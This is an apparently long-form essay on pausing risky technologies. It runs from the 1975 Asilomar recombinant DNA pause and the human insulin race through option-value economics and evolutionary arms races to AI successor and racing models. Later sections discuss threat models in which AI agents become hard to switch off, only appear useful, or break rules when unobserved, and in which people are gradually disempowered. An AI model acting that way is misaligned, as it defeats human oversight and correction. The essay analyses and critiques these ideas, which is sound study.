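Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in some animals and put it into *E. coli*. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the project to Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, who asked what would happen if the bacteria got into people. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the plan, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made gene splicing much easier. Scientists who had not thought about the risks began calling Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment."

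In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until people understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. The letter's 11 signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

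About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. The talks stalled until the last evening, when several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions would be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments would still have to wait, including those that spliced DNA from very dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

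A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the recommendations as interim rules as soon as the meeting ended. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months, though some writers count it as two years because the NIH did not issue full guidelines until June 1976.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good practice. P3 required lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment. At the middle level, scientists had to use a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million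 would survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH later loosened the rules in stages. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for the US Congress, lists the main steps after 1979.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Call for a voluntary pause |
| February 1975 | Most work resumes under interim rules |
| June 1976 | First NIH guidelines |
| January 1979 | First revision, with exemptions for many experiments and lighter precautions for others |
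| January 1980 | Lighter precautions for many experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* in about 80 percent of studies |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

### The race for human insulin

People with diabetes were then injecting insulin from the glands of pigs and cattle. The supply was limited, and animal insulin caused bad reactions in some patients, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly, the main American producer, recalled that the company began worrying about a shortage in the early 1970s. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might make an unlimited supply. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the first scientists to do this could expect lucrative contracts and probably a Nobel Prize,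 and that critics suspected some of them of taking shortcuts.

Three groups led the race. Walter Gilbert ran one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a company Boyer founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. It funded work by Boyer's UCSF laboratory and by chemists at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles.

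The university groups started with pancreas cells. They extracted the molecules that carry a gene's instructions and used an enzyme to turn those instructions back into DNA. Genentech's chemists built the gene from off-the-shelf chemicals. This taught them less about how genes work, but the NIH rules did not cover synthetic DNA, according to Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*.

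The rules first caused trouble at UCSF. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new carrier for moving genes into bacteria, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had recently arrived from Germany, used it to copy the rat insulin gene, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were different. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Ullrich learned of the problem by February 4, confirmed his success on March 2 and destroyed the bacteria on March 19. He repeated the work with another carrier after its certification in April, and the group announced the result in May without mentioning the breach. The mistake delayed the group by less than three months. The uncertified carrier was the safer of the two, so in this case following the rules slightly increased the risk.

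The rules mattered more once the groups turned to human genes. Copying natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and nearly all of those belonged to military germ-warfare centers. Eli Lilly, which was now funding the UCSF group, sent Ullrich to a company facility in France, where the rules were slightly looser. Gilbert and three colleagues got one month at Porton Down, a British military research center. Both attempts failed, partly because samples became contaminated before or during the trips. Genentech's scientists worked in a leased warehouse near San Francisco and at City of Hope, and on August 24, 1978, they produced human insulin in bacteria.

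Genentech might have won anyway. It had already made a simpler human hormone by the same method in 1977. It also cared only about making a product, while the university groups wanted to train students and study genes as well. Stern thinks Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if his work in France had gone well. Gilbert's team might have produced insulin at about the same time, but in a form much further from a usable drug.

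The pause and the rules probably did little to delay human insulin, because the winning method was exempt. Stern dates the first sales to 1983, nearly five years after the laboratory success, and most of that time went into raising yields, building plants and getting approval. The rules did delay work on natural human genes, perhaps by a year or two. Genentech's competition with the universities helped by adding a second method when nobody knew which would work. But one sponsor could have paid for both, and Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* notes that Eli Lilly had already signed contracts with competing institutions. The Danish company Novo found a third method, chemically converting pig insulin into human insulin, and brought the product to market in 1982.

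### What waiting is worth

In the same year as Berg's letter, economists worked out when it is better to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but the wilderness can't be brought back once it is built on. If people will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The French economist Claude Henry independently published a similar analysis.

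Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in simple steps. Let A be the later payoff from going ahead and B the later payoff from holding back, both uncertain today. Someone who will learn the facts before choosing can expect the average of whichever turns out better, written E[max(A, B)]. Someone who has to choose without learning gets only the better of the two averages, max(E[A], E[B]). The option value is the difference:

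E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

It can never be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, with a benefit of 100, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful, with a loss of 300. Nobody can withdraw it after release. Delay shrinks the benefit or loss by a tenth.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
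|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 270 | 18 |

The option value is 72 − 18 = 54. The gain over going ahead now is 52, because the delay itself subtracts 2. Economists call both quantities "option value", and Traeger (2014) explains how they are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

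Waiting can be worthwhile even if people learn only part of the answer. If a test would catch half of all harmful technologies and never flag a harmless one, waiting would be worth 72 − 27 = 45. But waiting is the better choice only if the harm is hard to reverse. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 20, going ahead now would be worth 80 − 4 = 76, and they would do better to release the technology and find out whether it does harm. This was roughly the case for a new pump or gauge on a steamboat.

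### If a rival goes ahead anyway

Suppose two laboratories could release this technology. The first gets the whole benefit if it releases first or if both wait. If the technology is harmful, the first laboratory suffers the full damage no matter who releases it.

Waiting is worth 72 to the first laboratory if its rival is certain to wait. If the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting is worth 0.2 × −300 = −60, because the laboratory gets none of the benefit and may still suffer the harm. Going ahead first is worth 20, so the laboratory should go ahead if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than about 39 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each may rush only because it expects the other to.

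The public's position is different because it gets the benefit no matter which laboratory wins. If the rival goes ahead, the public can still expect 20. In this example, the public therefore loses nothing from an attempt to pause unless the rival is more careless or more likely to misuse the technology. People who oppose a pause usually believe this of their rival.

A laboratory with no rival may also rush. If it bore only a tenth of the harm, going ahead now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74 to it, more than the 72 it could expect from waiting.

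### When a pause keeps a choice open

According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. A pause in a competitive field must also have a way to end, include rivals, and not make waiting too dangerous.

The organizers of the 1974 pause said what would justify resuming the work and called a meeting to decide, and most of it restarted on schedule. The guidelines that replaced the pause were harder to change. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. The NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The 1979 version had such a procedure and allowed for ending the rules altogether.

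Scientists learned less during the pause than they might have. Seven months was too short for experiments on the hazards, though the Asilomar meeting persuaded people that weakened bacteria could make the work much safer. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted more experts on infection, who already knew that K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Later, opponents of gene splicing sued to block an NIH study that put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. The government won the case in 1978, and the study found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

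Rivals joined almost completely. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation during the voluntary phase, and he attributes scientists' respect for the rules first to real fear of an accident and then to a fear of losing public trust. The field was small, and several of its leading competitors had signed the letter. Laboratory staff would also have been the first to fall ill, so scientists bore an unusually large share of the risk. Once the NIH had guidelines, it could cut off funding to anyone who broke them. Most companies followed them voluntarily. (AI companies that call for an option to slow down can rely on few of these advantages.)

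Cooperation lasted partly because the pause was short. Cook-Deegan compares it to a caution flag in a car race, and thinks drivers would not have accepted "a permanent governor on the engine." In 1980 an American doctor, Martin Cline, violated US rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. A pause by university scientists could not stop the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 but then secretly began a large program to develop them, partly through gene splicing.

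Few people in 1974 recognized the dangers of existing treatments, so waiting seemed safe. Patients with diabetes had animal insulin, and there was no epidemic that gene splicing might have stopped. But doctors treated some unusually short children with growth hormone from human corpses, which transmitted a brain disease that later killed more than 200 people worldwide. Some of them received contaminated doses in the mid-1980s, shortly before Genentech's synthetic hormone came into use. Nobody knows whether an earlier start would have brought the synthetic hormone to market sooner, but even a small delay at the beginning of a technology can cause harm that nobody can measure.

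### Prudence or a scare?

Many scientists remember Asilomar with pride. Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer, who both helped organize the meeting, wrote 20 years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that it had marked the beginning of an exceptional era for science. The National Library of Medicine writes that the pause slowed progress only briefly and that a common set of rules helped the work go forward safely. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, the resulting rules are still in force in the United States and have influenced safety rules around the world.

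Others saw the episode as a harmful scare. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response," and by 1977 even Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous." The publicity alarmed people outside science. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, voted in 1976 to halt the riskier experiments for three months, and the halt lasted about seven. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, one with fines of up to $50,000. None became law, but the threat of new rules alone can discourage research. Gans (2024) cites a study that found that patents on medical implants fell 35 percent after it emerged that product liability might be extended.

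Within a few years, experience had shown that ordinary gene splicing posed minimal danger. That doesn't prove the pause was a mistake, because a good policy of caution will usually produce false alarms. In the worked example, waiting is clearly right, even though 80 percent of the time the technology turns out to be harmless and people have lost a tenth of its value for nothing.

The case for waiting depends on how likely harm seemed at the time. With the same payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above about 3 percent. If waiting loses 1 percent of the value instead of 10, the threshold falls to about a third of 1 percent. The pause looks reasonable because little was lost by delaying two kinds of experiment for seven months, and in 1974 the people who knew the technique best could not rule out a disaster. The frozen rules of 1976 to 1978 are harder to defend, because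 evidence that the risk was small had begun to arrive and the NIH had no quick way to act on it.

### Going ahead gradually

People can also adopt a risky technology a little at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can adopt a powerful new technology, such as generative AI, while people gradually learn how dangerous it is. They find that the best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up.

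One of their surprising results is that faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A technology that improves faster offers more benefits, but it would also do more damage if it turned out to be harmful, and when the damage is large enough, this added risk outweighs the added benefits.

Firms in the model adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough, presumably because a failure does more harm in some sectors than in others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy in the model combined a tax on the technology with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

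Gans argues that this case for delay depends on how people learn about the technology's harms. If they can discover them only by using the technology, slower adoption also slows learning, and faster adoption may be better, especially if adoption is reversible.

A small trial is often the best compromise. Suppose the only way to learn whether the technology in the earlier example is harmful is to use it. Releasing a tenth of it now and deciding about the rest later would be worth about 67 if a tenth of the release could do only a tenth of the harm. But if even a small release could do the full damage, as a contagious germ might, the trial would be worth only about 13, less than releasing it all at once. The weakened bacteria that scientists adopted after Asilomar were valuable because they made a mistake in one laboratory much less likely to spread, so scientists could learn from small experiments.

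### Standing still can also close off choices

Waiting does not keep a choice open forever. If each year of delay removed a tenth of the remaining benefit in the worked example, waiting up to 13 years for a conclusive answer would be better than going ahead at once, but waiting longer would be worse. (Calculations of how long to delay superintelligence involve similar trade-offs.) During a long halt, skilled people may also leave the field, and temporary rules may gain supporters who want to keep them.

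American research on human embryos and fetuses shows how a pause can turn into a ban. In 1974 Congress halted some fetal research until a commission could report. The commission recommended that most of the work continue and that an ethics board review the difficult cases, including research on in vitro fertilization (IVF). But the government let the board lapse in 1980 and kept the rule requiring its approval. Nobody could then approve federal money for IVF research until Congress removed the barrier in 1993.

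The research continued in private clinics. In 1988 a congressional agency concluded that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing the work. The ban had strong supporters who objected to the research on moral grounds, and more information would not have changed their minds. Their goal was to stop the research, so it is unfair to judge the ban only as a failed pause. But the ban left the government with less control than it would have had by funding and supervising the work.

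Keeping a choice open therefore usually requires people to keep studying the hazard, improving the safeguards and maintaining enough expertise to make the decision. *Radical Optionality*, an essay about AI policy, argues that governments should build that capacity now, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave them unable to act at all. In the mid-1970s, while gene splicing was on hold or tightly restricted, biologists found much faster ways to read DNA and improved the methods for building genes from chemicals. Genentech's partners then developed those methods further to make human insulin.

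## Competition between species, and between humans and their successors

The competitors discussed so far have been people, competing over tools, territory, drugs and knowledge. Some writers extend the argument to competition between species, which they point out produced sharper senses, faster legs and perhaps intelligence. A few conclude that humanity should welcome machines that may one day outcompete it. The biology behind this argument is mostly sound, but the losing species may go extinct.

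### What predators and prey built

In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) borrowed the Cold War term "arms race" to describe evolution in which each side adapts to the other. When foxes get faster, slow rabbits die young, so the next generation of rabbits is faster, and then slow foxes go hungry. If this continues, both species can change a great deal.

In an arms race between species, selection may be stronger on one side. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses dinner, so rabbits may evolve speed faster than foxes do. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. They thought an arms race could end with one side extinct, settle into an arrangement that suits both, as between flowers and bees, or cycle forever.

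The oldest known example comes from South Australia, where a small armored animal lived more than 500 million years ago. *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey* examined its fossil plates, more than 200 of which have holes made by a predator. The share of plates with holes rose over time, and plates tended to be thicker when that share was higher.

Bats evolved echolocation about 50 million years ago. Many hawkmoths later evolved ears that can hear bats, and *The repeated evolution of anti-bat bioacoustics in hawkmoths* found that most of the species with ears answer a bat's call with ultrasound of their own, a response that evolved several times. Arms races have also produced agility as well as speed. According to *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey*, wild cheetahs reached 42 miles an hour but slowed five to eight seconds before the end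 of a hunt so they could turn with their prey.

The paleontologist Geerat Vermeij thinks that enemies have driven much of evolution, a hypothesis he calls escalation. In *Evolution in the Consumer Age* (2002), he argues that predators have led in senses, movement and force, while prey have led only in passive defenses such as armor, poison and size. Escalation came in bursts, while the food supply was generally growing. The University of Michigan's *Escalating arms race* describes a study that fits this well. As predatory sea urchins diversified, so did the crinoids (relatives of starfish) that could move, while those fixed in place became less diverse. But Lucas and Hunt (2023), in *There was no Mesozoic marine revolution*, reject the best-known burst in Vermeij's account, which he placed in the seas of the dinosaur age.

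The evidence is weaker for intelligence. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes a computer experiment in which simulated prey that evolved alongside predators developed more intelligent behavior. As a kind of spillover, they also got better at finding food, apparently by reusing abilities they had evolved to detect and escape predators. But prey can also survive by evolving armor or spines, and animals that do so tend to have smaller brains.

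Human brains tripled in size over the past 2.5 million years, and researchers disagree about whether rivalry was the cause. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* considers the evidence for ecological causes, such as diet, relatively weak, and finds that population density mattered much more than climate or parasites. By contrast, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which brains reach modern size because food is hard to get and people can keep learning from accumulated knowledge, not because of cooperation or competition.

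Much of what arms races produce is waste. Dawkins later gave the example of a forest, where a tall trunk takes a lot of energy to grow and gets a tree more light only if its neighbors are shorter. If every tree stopped at 10 feet, each would get about as much sun as it does at 100, but one that grew to 15 would shade the rest. The trees are in the same position as Hoffman's warring kings. In the publisher's description of *Evolution and Escalation*, Vermeij writes that the fossil record contains "sobering lessons" about the futility of arms races between nations.

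### The other humans

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species alive today, but several others existed when it began its main expansion out of Africa, about 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. They included Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans farther east, and probably a very small species on the Indonesian island of Flores.

The best evidence comes from Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago after sharing Europe with *Homo sapiens* for several thousand years. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into four groups: climate, small population size, interbreeding and competition. More than one of these explanations could be right.

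Climate probably weakened the Neanderthals. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate was shrinking. But that area had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals survived both times. They also recovered from a later setback. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that most late Neanderthals in Europe came from a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago and then spread.

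There may have been only a few thousand Neanderthals, compared with 10 to 100 times as many *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance might have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct without any competition. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 specialists and found that demography was their favorite explanation for the extinction. However, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* examined DNA from 27 individuals and found no sign of mating between close relatives and no buildup of harmful mutations, so those groups, at least, don't seem to have been in genetic decline.

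The species interbred, since most people outside Africa have 1 or 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Amadei and colleagues calculate that interbreeding could have absorbed the Neanderthals almost completely in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither species had any advantage. In a simpler calculation, if newcomers make up half a percent of the parents in each generation, the original ancestry falls to 0.995⁸⁰⁰, or under 2 percent, after 800 generations (about 20,000 years). But the study of 27 Neanderthals found no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in them, although both species lived in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago.

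Competition between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* is hard to trace. In theory, two species that live in the same way on the same food can't coexist indefinitely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links the two groups' coexistence to how many large plant-eating animals the land could support. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation. But competition doesn't require violence, because hunters who take most of the deer can starve a neighboring group without meeting it.

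Neanderthals had survived similar climates before, so their extinction was probably due mainly to the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. It is still unclear whether competition, interbreeding or the newcomers' numbers mattered most.

Even if competition did destroy the Neanderthals, it explains little of what *Homo sapiens* did later. Our species evolved mostly in Africa, with a brain no larger than a Neanderthal's, and probably had most of its important abilities before it settled Europe. Displacing the Neanderthals gave it more territory. If they had survived, there would be at least two human species, and nobody can say what the Neanderthals would have contributed.

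### Welcoming the successors

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Because machines were improving much faster than animals, Butler wrote, "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people for fuel, repairs and reproduction, but he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

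He was at least half joking, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* places him among several people at the time who wrote about machines that reproduce and evolve. His argument that machines would treat people kindly works only while machines need people. Americans similarly kept far fewer horses and mules after tractors and trucks took over the animals' work, with the number falling from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

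In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture and surpass it. But in *Robot* (1999), he wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor, citing the South American marsupials displaced by mammals from the north. Opossums, however, survived and spread north. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of energy and space until people could not afford to live. He expected governments to prevent this for a while by taxing the robots' companies.

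Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, is probably the best-known scientist who now welcomes AI successors. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization can decide for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
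3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton includes technologically enhanced humans among the possible successors and thinks that succession can be good. His talk summary *The future of AI* presents AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He also distrusts the central authority that strict control would require. In BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he favors mutually beneficial cooperation between people or machines with different goals.

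This case is reasonable, and parts of it are hard to dismiss. Few people regret that earlier apes gave way to humans. If some machines turn out to have feelings, keeping them in permanent servitude would be a great wrong. Some people who accept succession attach conditions to it. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series about "worthy" successors, by which he means beings so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let them determine the future.

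The four steps are weaker as a reason to approve of succession. The first step describes the present, but rivals have sometimes agreed on common rules, as the nuclear powers did on atmospheric testing. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as doctors still treat aging as a problem although it has been inevitable so far.

### What selection favors

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether evolution leads to good outcomes. The apparent progress from single cells to people may not continue, and it is limited evidence of where evolution leads, because any observers looking back would see a history that had produced them.

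He described two ways evolution could go wrong even as life became more complex and productive. In one, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, until a thriving economy contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, minds give up humor, love, play and art because rivals that only work would otherwise outcompete them. People may have evolved some of these habits to display their health and intelligence, and minds that could inspect one another directly would not need such displays.

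Suppose 99 percent of the world's wealth belongs to people who spend a tenth of their returns on things they enjoy, and 1 percent belongs to agents that reinvest everything. If the first group's wealth grows by 4.5 percent a year and the second's by 5 percent, the agents will own half of the world's wealth after about 960 years. If fast digital minds raised those rates to 90 and 100 percent, the agents would own half after about 90 years.

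The first group keeps getting richer, so a falling share need not hurt it as long as the agents respect its property and the two groups don't need the same scarce things. If they do need the same things, the first group can end up worse off, as in Moravec's bidding war.

Bostrom concluded that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could change which behavior succeeds. It might be a democratic world government, and could tax growth pursued for its own sake or subsidize the things people value. But if a singleton went wrong, its critics would have no neighboring state to flee to, and such refuges were the main benefit of Europe's political division.

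*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI agents sold by competing companies. Hendrycks starts from three conditions identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Any population that meets all three will evolve, whether or not it is alive. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet them, because buyers will want different agents, developers will build new agents from old ones, and people will copy the most successful.

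The Price equation describes how fast a trait spreads. If copies are exact, the change in a trait's average in each generation is

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 1 percent of agents will break the law when they can get away with it, and companies copy those agents 10 percent more often than the others. After one round their share is 1.1 percent, and after 49 rounds it is more than half. Human generations take decades, but companies can replace software in weeks. Welfare appears nowhere in the equation. It matters only if it happens to affect how many copies an agent leaves.

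Hendrycks then argues that selection favors selfishness, which he defines as behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent that is hard to switch off, or only appears useful, may outlast an honest one. Competition also leads companies and armies to give agents more freedom and less supervision. Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less transparent. People could inspect the rules in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the learning systems that replaced such programs are much harder to understand.

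The strongest objection is that AI evolution looks more like breeding than natural selection, because developers choose what to copy and customers want products that obey them. Hendrycks answers that buyers can select only for what they notice. Dog breeding supports both sides, since it produced loyal dogs but also flat-faced ones that buyers chose for their looks and that struggle to breathe.

Another objection is that evolution often produces cooperation. Hendrycks replies that cooperation depends largely on kinship or on having something to trade, so AI agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. A third problem is that his definition often counts an agent as selfish just for taking over somebody's job. Selection for selfishness in this sense is very likely, but less alarming than selection for deceit. His three conditions make harmful selection plausible, but don't show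 that it will override deliberate human choices.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose out even if no AI system were hostile to them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
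2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles, and anyone who keeps relying on people falls behind.
3. As the need for people shrinks, strikes, boycotts and tax revolts lose their force.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company with no human workers can still lobby a government that lives on its taxes.
5. People may eventually have too little influence to reverse the process, and perhaps too little to protect their basic needs.

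If so, the result would be an existential catastrophe, even without any sudden leap in technology. This argument is the reverse of Butler's case for kindness, because it concerns what happens when the dependence ends. Oil states offer some support for it, since many governments that rely on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter.

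*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Serious unrest could interrupt that progress, because chip factories and power grids need a working society. People might also use the influence they still have to tax AI and share the proceeds. Rivalry among AI companies and between states makes this harder, since a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination as well as regulation. The early steps of their argument seem likely if AI keeps improving, but the last one depends on people failing to act for a long time.

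### Better for whom?

People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether more capable beings would make the future better if those beings were not human and might not share human values.

People could disagree about whether it would be better for humanity to continue for a million years with roughly its present abilities, or for the last generation to peacefully choose to have no children and leave everything to far more capable machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI scientist quoted by Hendrycks, finds "beauty, grandeur, and greatness" in being a small part of the universe's movement toward complexity. Someone who shares that view may prefer the machines. Someone who cares about welfare will first ask whether the machines are conscious and have good lives. Someone else might accept both and still prefer the human future, because it contains people and continues things people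 love.

The physicist Max Tegmark reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for siding with humans. The charge is fair against someone who thinks a machine's suffering could never matter, but less convincing against someone who wants humanity to survive, since that doesn't require thinking other beings worthless.

Capability alone is a poor reason to prefer a future, because capability helps beings get what they want and its value depends on what that is. For example, the world would not be better if the lancet liver fluke were more intelligent. Hendrycks describes how this parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

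Comparing successors to children doesn't settle whether it would be acceptable for them to replace humans. Children surprise their parents, but they share nearly all human needs and feelings, and adults influence them for years. A successor that is happy and kind but indifferent to most of what people care about is harder to judge, and reasonable people disagree about it. A Neanderthal who could foresee modern medicine and music might admire both and still object to the extinction of Neanderthals.

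Humanity does not need to settle this quickly, because people can hand over to successors later, but an extinct humanity cannot return. Hendrycks argues that even someone who wants machines to fill the universe would lose at most a few colonized galaxies for each year of delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. For someone with only that goal, a year spent checking that the successors are worth having would be justified if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in five billion, provided that waiting did not add a comparable risk.

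## What models and an experiment say about racing AI developers

While a developer spends a year checking its AI, its rivals can keep working on theirs. Since 2013, economists and others have built mathematical models of this problem. The models take the danger of AI as given and are used to work out what self-interested developers would do about it, so they can't show how dangerous AI is. They are most useful for finding out which facts matter.

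### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model that later papers still cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability x between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

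A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, a team with capability x and safety level s wins with probability x − s. Its win is worth something only if the AI is safe, which has probability s, so the team maximizes (x − s) × s by choosing s = x/2. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

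Now suppose both teams can see each other's capabilities. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. If the lead is 0.3, its safety level is 0.3. The model gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
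| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, as most people would expect. *Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that information about where teams stand can also increase the danger. A team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to gamble, but a team that knows it is behind does, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to respond.

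Lower enmity between teams greatly reduces the risk of disaster. If each of the five teams in the top row thought a rival's safe win was worth half as much as its own, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that firms may well prefer a rival's win to a disaster, for example if being first is not a huge advantage. A binding promise to share enormous AI profits would also lower enmity, because losing would be less bad for a firm.

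### Racing for something not worth having

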